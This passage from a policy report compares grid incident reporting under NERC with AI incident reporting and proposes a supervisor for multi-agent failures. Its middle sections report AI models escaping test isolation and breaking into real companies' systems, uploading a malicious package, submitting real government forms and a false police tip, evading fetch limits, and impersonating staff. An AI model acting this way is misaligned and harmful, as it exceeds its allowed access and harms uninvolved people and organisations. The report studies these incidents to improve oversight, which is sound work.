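The company loses little by disclosing the lapse, and the regulator learns of something it might not have found. Deterrence weakens only slightly, because the expected penalty for a late test was already small.

This leniency is limited because regional entities judge a violation by the harm it could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. If a crew leaves the protection on a major line disabled for a day and by luck there is no fault, the line's owner and its neighbours could learn a lot from the near miss. But the lapse could have led to a cascade, so the owner cannot count on a regional entity accepting that the risk was minimal. Self-logging therefore offers the most protection for the lapses that other companies can learn least from. The owner can still self-report the violation and ask for a lower penalty, but it does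 not know in advance how large the reduction will be.

### A forum without the regulator

Utilities have also created a place to discuss mistakes without NERC. The North American Transmission Forum began inside NERC in 2007 and became independent in 2010. It was modelled on INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. Its members own or operate most of the high-voltage transmission in the United States and Canada. They exchange confidential accounts of equipment failures and operating problems, and send teams of experts to review one another's work.

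The Forum has ties to NERC. Tom Galloway, who presented the May 2011 draft of the event analysis process as NERC's chief reliability officer, later ran the Forum. The agendas for NERC's board meetings in 2011 and 2012 include reports from the Forum. Lessons can therefore pass from the Forum to NERC after members have removed anything that might embarrass or incriminate them.

The arrangement comes closer than NERC's own process to having a receiver of reports that is separate from the enforcer. Its weakness is that outsiders cannot see whether members follow the advice they receive. Section 215 gives the Forum's documents no special protection from FERC, so their confidentiality depends partly on regulators choosing not to ask for them. The Forum is also for transmission companies, while many newer grid problems begin in solar farms and data centres. Power plant owners have a separate forum.

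The Forum's existence suggests that companies want to tell one another things they would not tell NERC. They may fear penalties, but they may also worry about lawsuits, journalists and attackers, or simply prefer advice from people who do the same job.

### The complaint that NERC hides violators' names

Companies complain that NERC's enforcement is too closely tied to its work of learning from failures, but other critics say NERC protects violators. NERC generally names the companies it penalises under its operating and planning standards, but for about a decade it withheld most names when it published penalties under its cybersecurity standards. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations by a company it did not identify. E&E News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company was Duke Energy.

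Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns for better grid security, requested the names of penalised companies under the Freedom of Information Act, and FERC released some of them. Supporters of disclosure argue that customers and state regulators cannot hold a utility to account for violations they do not know about. A utility might ask a state regulator to let it charge customers for a security programme that the regulator does not know has failed. Utilities reply that attackers can work out where to look from a published name and a description of the violation.

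In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise: NERC would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty amount, but not the technical details. They abandoned it in September 2020 and decided that NERC would file its cybersecurity penalties entirely in confidence. The public now learns less than it did before the complaints, when NERC published edited descriptions of what had gone wrong.

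The utilities' argument is strongest for weaknesses that still exist, and weaker for a violation that a company corrected years ago, unless naming the company would reveal something lasting about its systems. Publishing names after a delay would give customers much of the information they need without helping attackers much, though someone would have to check that the company had fixed the problem.

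Anonymity is easier to justify in lessons learned than in penalties, because engineers can learn from a badly configured server without knowing who owned it, while customers need to know which utility was penalized to judge it. For events in category 3 and above, NERC also planned in its 2012 manual to have companies share their full reports on a secure website with people who had signed a confidentiality agreement. This would let other engineers read more than the public could.

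### Do penalties silence companies?

There is little evidence that enforcement discourages companies from reporting to NERC. The clearest is a complaint that NERC passed on to FERC before the 2010 order, which came from companies that would benefit from weaker enforcement. FERC responded with guidance but did not measure the effect. Sharp falls in reporting by Danish aviation staff and Dutch air traffic controllers make the complaint plausible, but those people were reacting to publicity and a criminal prosecution. NERC's penalties fall on companies, and an engineer does not risk prison for writing a brief report.

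There is also some evidence on the other side. Companies themselves report most of the violations that NERC and the regional entities handle, and WECC and NERC were able to publish a detailed, unflattering analysis of the 2025 Wyoming blackout. However, most self-reported violations are minor and carry no penalty, and a blackout of that size could not have been kept secret.

The effect of penalties probably depends on how easily others could find out. The last column of this table is inferred from the incentives, since nobody seems to have measured this effect.

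| What the company knows | Could others find out? | Likely effect of penalties on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A power plant producing 2,000 megawatts has disconnected | Yes, within seconds, because the grid's frequency drops | Very small |
| A relay had the wrong setting | Yes, if investigators ask for the records | Small after a large event, larger after a minor one |
| Managers had known about the setting for a year and put off fixing it | Only if someone wrote it down or talks | Large |
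| The wrong setting nearly caused an outage, but a colleague noticed in time | Hardly ever | Large |

NERC is therefore unlikely to miss many large disturbances. It is more likely to lack information about near misses and about the decisions that led to the events it does know about, which are the hardest things to learn any other way.

NERC already has data it could use to test whether investigations distort companies' explanations. It could compare events of similar size and type, some with a compliance investigation and some without, and count how often companies cite a management or organisational cause in their own reports. If companies under investigation cite such causes less often, while independent experts find them just as often in both groups, penalties are probably making the reports less candid. Investigators tend to choose events in which they already suspect bad management,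 which would raise the number of organisational causes in the investigated group. If those companies still cited fewer of them, the result would be more convincing.

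## How AI incidents are reported and studied today

Grid operators know within seconds when a large power plant disconnects, but when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the only clear trace may be in the logs of the company running the test. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from AI developers that searched their own logs in 2026 and published what they found, often months after the event. Existing reporting laws don't cover most of what the developers found.

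### What Anthropic found, and how late

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Each test required the model to find hidden data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

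- One model found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Another uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
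- A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. In August, while gathering records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and reported that a much wider search had found nothing else as severe.

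A set of lesser incidents followed a month later, some involving government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request.

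Officials soon identified two of them. One was the State Department, where a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that it looked for the real form when the practice one failed to load. The other was the Philadelphia police, who received an invented witness account of an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model that sent it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

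| What Claude models did | When | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into outside systems (fourth incident) | January | August | By September 9 |
| Broke into three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Submitted visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |
| Sent a false murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

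According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic called them. The website had marked it as spam. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days, until it found the tip in its logs on September 28.

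A law that sets a reporting deadline starting at discovery could have shortened only the last nine days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that reporting duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. Such a deadline can discourage companies from searching their logs, because a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic searched its logs anyway, and has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

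### What companies have to report

Five sets of rules or commitments apply, or will soon apply, to AI developers in Europe and the United States. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities |
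| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, and a few narrower cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
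| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; reporting process still in design | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | The White House task force, for now |

The EU's high-risk category covers AI used in fields such as hiring and credit, or built into products such as medical devices. Both the companies that develop these systems and the companies that use them will have duties, so an employer whose hiring software causes a serious incident will have to tell the developer and the authorities.

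The rules for the largest general-purpose models matter more for agents, because most agents run on such models. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers that sign it promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise a later report that includes the root cause and any relevant data on near misses, which none of the other arrangements mention.

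California's reporting requirements for AI incidents are much narrower than their reputation suggests. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* simply lists "loss of control" as reportable. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception materially increases such a risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

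Few AI incidents so far have come near these thresholds. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the Oxford research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, while OpenAI did notify the EU. The incidents Anthropic disclosed would probably have fallen below California's threshold too, because none appears to have injured anyone and Anthropic found no sign in the four break-ins that Claude had tried to hide what it did. By contrast, NERC's lowest numbered category includes events such as a control room losing its screens for half an hour, even if every customer still has power.

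### Who can read a report, and who can use it

A Californian incident report gives the date and nature of the incident. It is exempt from the state's public records law, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general also enforces SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow the safety framework it has to publish. A frank incident report could be good evidence of that failure, and nothing in the law prevents the attorney general from using it.

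California has ended up close to NERC's position, where reports are kept from the public but not from the enforcer. The state also has two ways to learn what a company leaves out of its reports. The law protects some employees from retaliation when they report dangers, and the reporting system must accept reports from the public, according to a summary of the bill by the law firm Sidley.

New York's legislature based the final version of the RAISE Act largely on California's law, but with a shorter reporting deadline and penalties that rise to $3 million for repeat violations. As in California, reporting an incident brings no immunity. State agencies can withhold trade secrets under New York's freedom-of-information law.

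The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive under it, but doesn't stop them from using a report in a penalty case. The developer of a large general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When authorities set a fine over a high-risk system, they must consider whether the company reported its own violation, but the company can't know in advance whether or how much this will reduce the fine.

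None of these laws offers the near immunity that would encourage companies to report incidents nobody else is likely to discover. This does less harm while the reporting thresholds are high. A company can hardly conceal 50 deaths, so fear of penalties should have little effect on whether it reports them. The lack of immunity will matter more if lawmakers extend the reporting duty to small incidents, as the response to Anthropic's disclosures suggests some of them want to.

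### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI developers signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Ten days later, after hearing about the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's AI task force said that companies must disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the task force leaders did not say how they would enforce this or what the penalty would be.

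The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The federal process could eventually replace California's. SB 53, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers would then meet the state's reporting requirement by complying with the federal rule.

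The federal government has not settled how it will treat companies that report incidents. In October the task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" and demanded full transparency towards the public and those affected. It has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. If agencies do this, the accord will come closer to non-punitive reporting than any of the three laws. But federal leniency would not bind state attorneys general or people who sue.

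Reuters reported on December 3 that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be in place. The auditors could still be useful, because they can check whether a company would notice a stray agent, which no incident report can show. Their independence will need watching, since each company will hire its own.

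### Databases and voluntary accounts

Researchers started collecting reports of AI failures before any of these laws existed. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, holds well over a thousand cases, mostly from news stories. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide what to accept. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers reports of incidents from the news.

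In February 2025 the OECD also published a reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that countries could describe incidents in the same way. It separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could. This means near misses can be reported too, as they can under category 0 in NERC's process. But nobody is required to use the framework.

Databases built from news reports contain only incidents that reached the news. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure did not know they had been broken into, so no journalist could have learned of it from them. The databases' totals, like NERC's count of near misses, are therefore a poor guide to how often things go wrong. After July 2026 the databases would have shown a jump in cases of models escaping from tests, although several of the incidents were months old and were found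 only because companies had started looking.

Companies' own accounts go deeper but are selective. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. They have less choice when someone outside the company also knows about an incident. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on unsanctioned actions that a Claude model took during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October together with an independent report, states that the actions occurred in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

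A smaller case that autumn worked in the same way. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they attempted a common kind of database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts in November, and Trajectory's described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was open because it knew the other would publish. Neely concedes that two reports from organisations with reputations to protect are thin evidence. Cases like this one, where nobody was harmed, are also the easiest to be candid about.

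### How these arrangements compare with the grid's

| Arrangement | Prompt notice | Analysis of causes | Sharing of lessons | Harm arising between several companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, for the grid | Mandatory, usually by the next business day | By the company, with outside review | Published lessons and alerts | Yes, for the grid's many owners, through joint analyses |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory for serious harm | By the company | No routine publication of causes | Only if a company can link its own system to the harm |
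| California and New York | Mandatory for extreme harm | Not required in the report | Annual totals in California | Not specifically |
| White House accord | Demanded, without a stated penalty | Process still in design | Voluntary practices from federal agencies | Process still in design |
| Public databases and the OECD | None | Only what sources reveal | Public records | Yes, if somebody has worked out what happened |
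| Companies' accounts | At the company's discretion | Sometimes deep, with outside reviewers | Public, but irregular | Rarely, since each company sees its own logs |

Notification is the most developed part of AI incident reporting, at least in the written rules. Analysis of causes is weaker because the EU, as GovAI points out, does not require an independent investigation, and the American states require less than the EU. The thorough inquiries have been voluntary. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, which evaluates AI models, eight weeks of access to Anthropic's records and staff, with an option to extend.

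Anthropic's change of explanation shows why a quick report is a poor basis for deciding on causes. In July it described the first three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Six weeks later it withdrew this explanation. It now thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. A misconfigured network can be fixed quickly, whereas a model that explains away evidence may need different training. A regulator that coded the incidents from the July account would have recorded all three as faulty test equipment. NERC's codes for small events carry the same risk of recording the wrong cause from an early report.

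Lessons have spread quickly when they made headlines. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers soon found similar incidents of their own. Duller lessons don't get that publicity. Trajectory's gap in oversight during a manager's leave, like the antivirus fault in NERC's collection, would be easy for others to fix, but nobody is responsible for making sure other testing firms hear about it. The closest thing to a private forum is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Like the utilities' forum, it does most of this out of public view.

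The last column of the table is the emptiest. Suppose a false rumour about an airline leads thousands of booking agents, built by five companies, to cancel their customers' tickets within minutes. The airline's systems fail and travellers are stranded. Each developer would see only sensible cancellations for users in its own logs, so none would have an obvious malfunction to report. California's law would not apply unless the harm was enormous. In Europe, each developer would have to recognise that its own model had contributed. The case would qualify under the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers "one or more AI systems", but someone would first have to combine the five sets of logs, and no one is responsible for doing that.

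The incidents disclosed so far provide little evidence about this kind of failure. All four break-ins that Anthropic described in September involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. That is reassuring about those four, but they all came from tests in which a model worked alone. Anthropic searched its own transcripts, which are the wrong place to look for problems that develop between different companies' agents.

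Some agents have no developer watching them. Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover open models, which anyone can download and run. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. When someone runs an open model on their own machine, its developer has no logs to search, so a reporting duty on developers does not cover the person who could notice a problem.

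## A monitoring and learning programme for an ecosystem of AI agents

When agents from different companies cause harm together, an ecosystem supervisor could combine the companies' logs and learn from them through a programme much like NERC's. Researchers have proposed many parts of such a programme for AI agents. Other parts, including the event scale below and all its thresholds, are untested inferences from the grid.

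### How agents fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high. It also lists seven conditions that can lead to such failures, including feedback loops and network effects, such as many agents having the same flaw.

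Later experiments show how agents can produce a bad result that none of them intended. Supply chains run by people are prone to the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows from the shop back to the factory. One cause is that buyers do not fully count goods they have ordered but not yet received. Language models make the same mistake, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026). In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain, the variance of orders from retailers run by language models was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a standard ordering rule.

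The number of agents can matter as much as how each one behaves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated stock market in which a large sale pushed the price down by 2.6%, a fall the market could absorb. With 200 agents built on a DeepSeek model, the sale turned into a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. Agents built on Google's Gemini bought some of the falling shares, but 600 such agents still caused a crash in 58% of runs.

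Other results are less consistent. Sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut one another until they were selling below cost, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that pricing agents could learn to keep prices high without messaging each other. In Federal Reserve experiments, agents followed the crowd less than people did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), which reviews those experiments, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in a live market.

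In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. No agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so a false statement could pass from one to the next unless the system included a check. Checks on outcomes could also miss bad conduct. In a dispute over a service contract, two agents filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed every such check, although the vendor's agent had disclosed information it was supposed to keep private.

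Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, so a supervisor set up now would have few real events to study. They argue for starting anyway, because monitoring and emergency brakes are cheaper to build before large populations of agents are running.

### Which parts researchers have already proposed

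*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that agents trade inside a controlled market. Each agent would have a permanent identifier tied to a verified legal owner, a tamper-proof log would record its actions, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity passed set limits.

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, consider organisations that share a set of rules, such as the sellers on one marketplace. They would report incidents to one another, test their agents together and monitor the whole population of agents. Each would also sign its own agents' action logs so that investigators could combine the logs and trust them.

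*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an incident report should contain and what information developers should keep for investigators. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response.

| NERC's activity | Published proposals for agents | Inferred from the grid |
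|---|---|---|
| Registering companies | Identifiers tied to legal owners (Tomašev and colleagues) | Registration by size, with copies of the same software counted together |
| Event categories | Criteria for escalation (Gomez and colleagues) | Numerical thresholds, starting with near misses |
| Brief reports | Contents and records to keep (Ezell and colleagues) | Deadlines, and questions about other agents |
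| Cause codes | Causes within one agent (Ezell and colleagues) and between agents (Hammond and colleagues; Shekkizhar and colleagues) | Links that record how one cause worsened another |
| Lessons and alerts | Shared incident reports (Reid and colleagues) | Two versions of each lesson, and three levels of alert |
| Forecasts | Joint testing (Reid and colleagues) | A reserve margin for services that many agents use |
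| Annual report | Live indicators of risk (Tomašev and colleagues) | Yearly figures, with an audit of closed events |

A supervisor also needs some power over its members, which Congress gave NERC in 2005. Reid and colleagues find that on the open internet nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to halt a cascade across platforms. The programme could therefore start where someone already controls access. A marketplace or payment network, for instance, could make taking part in the programme a condition of use.

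### An event scale without megawatts

NERC can rank most disturbances quickly because it can measure their effects in megawatts. The effects of agents' actions have no common unit, so a supervisor would need several measures.

The number of agents affected is a poor measure, because one owner can start thousands. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. It is better to count operators, the separate people or organisations that run agents. The amount of money involved is useful if it includes only transactions that owners reverse or would not have approved, since total trading volume is a weak indicator of harm. Lost service can be measured in customer-hours, the number of customers multiplied by the hours they went without service.

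The time it takes to regain control of an agent is informative but not enough on its own, because an agent that nobody can stop for a week might do something harmless in that time, such as downloading weather reports.

| Category | Money in unintended transactions | Service lost, in customer-hours | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below $1 million | Below 10,000 | Any near miss that someone reports |
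| 1 | $1–10 million | 10,000–100,000 | Agents of 10 or more operators make the same mistake within a day; an operator cannot see or stop its agents for 30 minutes or more |
| 2 | $10–100 million | 100,000–1 million | Agents of 100 or more operators make the same mistake within a day |
| 3 | $100 million–1 billion | 1–10 million | Any death; an agent copies itself beyond its owner's control |
| 4 | $1–10 billion | 10–100 million | More than 50 deaths |
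| 5 | $10 billion or more | 100 million or more | None |

As at NERC, an event that fits more than one category goes in the highest. An event moves up one category if some agents are still out of control 24 hours after the first attempt to stop them.

The thresholds are guesses, but familiar cases give some sense of their size. A blackout affecting 50 million people, like the one in 2003, would reach category 5 after two hours. California's definition of a catastrophe begins at about category 4, so the scale would also cover near misses and events in categories 1 to 3, which the state's threshold leaves out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, uses a five-level scale whose top level starts at $100 billion. That scale is better suited to ranking catastrophes than to finding their early signs.

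The scale takes two features from Gomez and colleagues. Some triggers, such as an agent copying itself, apply before anyone is harmed, and the supervisor would add together small incidents that share a cause. EU rules on computer failures in finance already require adding incidents together in this way, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU's AI Act or California's law.

Categories discard information. The international scale for nuclear accidents stops at 7, but *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) calculated that Fukushima would have needed a score of 10.6 to fit the pattern of smaller accidents. The supervisor should therefore publish the dollars and customer-hours along with the category, and adjust the thresholds once it has a year or two of events.

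### Brief reports and codes for what happens between agents

Ezell and colleagues want an incident report to give the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent used, and the non-sensitive parts of its log. Developers would keep the full log in case investigators asked for it. At the time, Anthropic deleted most users' data after 30 days by default. A supervisor could ask for 90 days for agents that can spend money, because a problem involving several companies may take weeks to recognise. But longer storage puts users' privacy at greater risk, so the rule should not cover every chatbot.

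Incident records tend to describe the system and the harm more fully than the interaction that connected them, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes of agents and the people around them. A brief report could fill the same gap between agents by asking three more questions:

1. What outside signal did the agent act on?
2. Which of its earlier actions were still unfinished?
3. Who else's agents probably received the same signal?

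Ezell and colleagues sort causes within one agent into three families: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They apply these to a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract private data. The software around the model failed to filter the email, which is a system factor. The email's presence in the inbox was a contextual factor. The assistant may also have mistaken the email's text for a request from its user, which would be a cognitive error. They use this last term without implying that the software has a human-like mind.

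A supervisor would need a fourth family for interactions. The research on agents that fail together suggests at least these codes:

| Code | What happened | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared response | Many agents reacted to one signal in the same way | Hammond and colleagues |
| Feedback loop | The agents' actions changed the signal they were acting on | Hammond and colleagues |
| Collusion | Agents cooperated where they should have competed | Hammond and colleagues |
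| Unchecked claim | An agent relied on another's false statement | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Mismatched records | Two parties recorded the same deal differently | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Lost limit | A restriction disappeared when one agent passed a task to another | Shekkizhar and colleagues |

When one cause makes another worse, as happened in Wyoming, NERC's codes do not show the link. The supervisor's analysts could record it by marking which cause amplified which. Three analysts could code each event separately before comparing results, as WECC's experts do.

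### An invented cascade: forty buyers and one false notice

Forty hospital groups buy surgical gloves from one distributor, each through its own purchasing agent. Four developers supply the agents, but all four copied one public template for placing orders. Each group uses 10,000 boxes a day, and its agent aims to have enough in stock or on the way to cover the delivery time plus five days. Delivery takes four days, so the target is 90,000 boxes. The distributor has 2 million boxes in its warehouse, and regular shipments from its factory cover ordinary demand.

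One morning the distributor's agent misreads a shipping record and posts a notice that delivery now takes eight days. The target rises to 130,000 boxes, and every purchasing agent orders an extra 40,000. These orders would be sensible if the notice were true, but no agent checks it.

The template has a fault that nobody has noticed. It counts an order only after the distributor has dispatched it, which usually takes an hour. The warehouse cannot dispatch 1.6 million extra boxes that fast. When the agents next check, six hours later, their orders still haven't been counted, so they place them again.

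| Hours after the notice | Extra boxes ordered so far | Price of a box | Value of that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 million | $5 | $8 million |
| 6 | 3.2 million | $5 | $8 million |
| 12 | 4.8 million | $10 | $16 million |
| 18 | 6.4 million | $10 | $16 million |

In the second round, the orders exceed the warehouse's stock, and the distributor's pricing agent doubles the price. The false notice has now come true, because anyone who orders gloves will wait much longer than eight days. The distributor has promised every box to the hospital groups, so 200 small clinics that order by hand get none for three days and postpone appointments for 4,000 patients. After 20 hours the distributor's staff notice the orders and start phoning the hospitals. The last agent stops three hours later, just before a fifth round.

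The orders total $48 million and the postponed appointments total 288,000 customer-hours (4,000 patients for 72 hours), and each figure puts the event in category 2. Forty operators and three hours without control would each put it in category 1. The higher category applies, so the event is category 2.

The distributor notifies the supervisor within a day, and the supervisor tells the hospitals and developers to preserve their logs. Brief reports arrive over the next ten days. Each hospital group writes that its agent responded to a false notice and spent $1.2 million, within its daily limit of $1.5 million. The distributor writes that its customers ordered too much. These accounts are all accurate, but none explains the event. In the joined logs, the analysts find 160 nearly identical orders in four bursts, which leads them to the template.

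They code the notice as false information (a contextual factor) and the template's fault as a system factor, and they add three interaction codes: unchecked claim, shared response and feedback loop. The links show how the causes combined, starting with the template's fault, which turned one reasonable order into four. One hospital group making that mistake alone would have taken 8% of the warehouse's stock, so the shortage also depended on the shared response.

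### From one event to lessons, alerts and stress tests

The published lesson can be short. Agents should count an order as soon as they place it, and confirm any sudden change in delivery time with a person or a second source. The lesson doesn't have to name the distributor or the hospitals. The supervisor also alerts everyone registered as using the template, including the developers, who can correct it for all their customers at once.

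The three levels of alert could work as NERC's do, but faster. A level 1 alert would only give information. A level 2 alert, which fits this case, would require operators to reply within a week. A level 3 alert would require a reply within 48 hours, and marketplaces would delay orders from the agents of operators who missed the deadline. NERC has no such power, and a supervisor should seldom need it for a fault like this one, because the correction is easy to find and make, and the grid's voluntary lessons have worked best for such problems.

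The market may still be unsafe after the template is corrected. The supervisor can check this with a version of NERC's reserve margin, comparing the warehouse's 2 million boxes with the most that agents might suddenly order together. With the fault, 13 hospital groups are enough to empty the warehouse. Without it, each group orders 40,000 extra boxes, so 40 groups order 1.6 million and leave a margin of 25%. If ten more groups start using such agents, the margin falls to zero, even though every agent is working correctly. A test with 40 agents would therefore be weak evidence of how a market with 60 would behave. The simulated stock market likewise behaved quite differently with 200 agents than with 300.

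Real stress tests would have to run many times, because agents' interactions can make repeated runs diverge even when demand is identical, as *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports. A supervisor could report the results using NERC's two measures, hours of shortage and unmet demand. The tests should also vary the mixture of models, though a mixture may not help if all the models depend on the same thing, as the forty purchasing agents depended on one notice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical paper, similarly concludes that dividing up and diversifying a population affects how far trouble spreads, but that only prevention or removing the common exposure lowers the underlying risk.

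A circuit breaker might have stopped the cascade at the start. The hospitals normally order 100,000 boxes in six hours, and the first round brought that to 1.7 million. A rule that held any orders beyond five times the normal volume until a person confirmed them would have led someone to telephone the distributor that morning. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that such guardrails must be set up in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. However, the same rule would delay orders at the start of an epidemic, when every hospital really needs more gloves.

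The supervisor's annual report would show whether the programme was working. Counts of events would rise as the number of agents grew, so the report should divide them by the value of what agents bought and sold. It should also give the typical time between the first mistaken action and the last agent stopping, and the share of operators who had carried out the actions in an alert within six months. Outside analysts could check the cause codes each year by reinvestigating a sample of closed events.

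Some harms would never appear as events. If pricing agents kept the price of gloves 3% too high for years, no single day would stand out. For such lasting harms, Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on a normal range and investigating when the figures leave it. That requires someone to establish first what is normal, and a price that was too high from the beginning would look normal.

### Who should receive the reports, and who may use them

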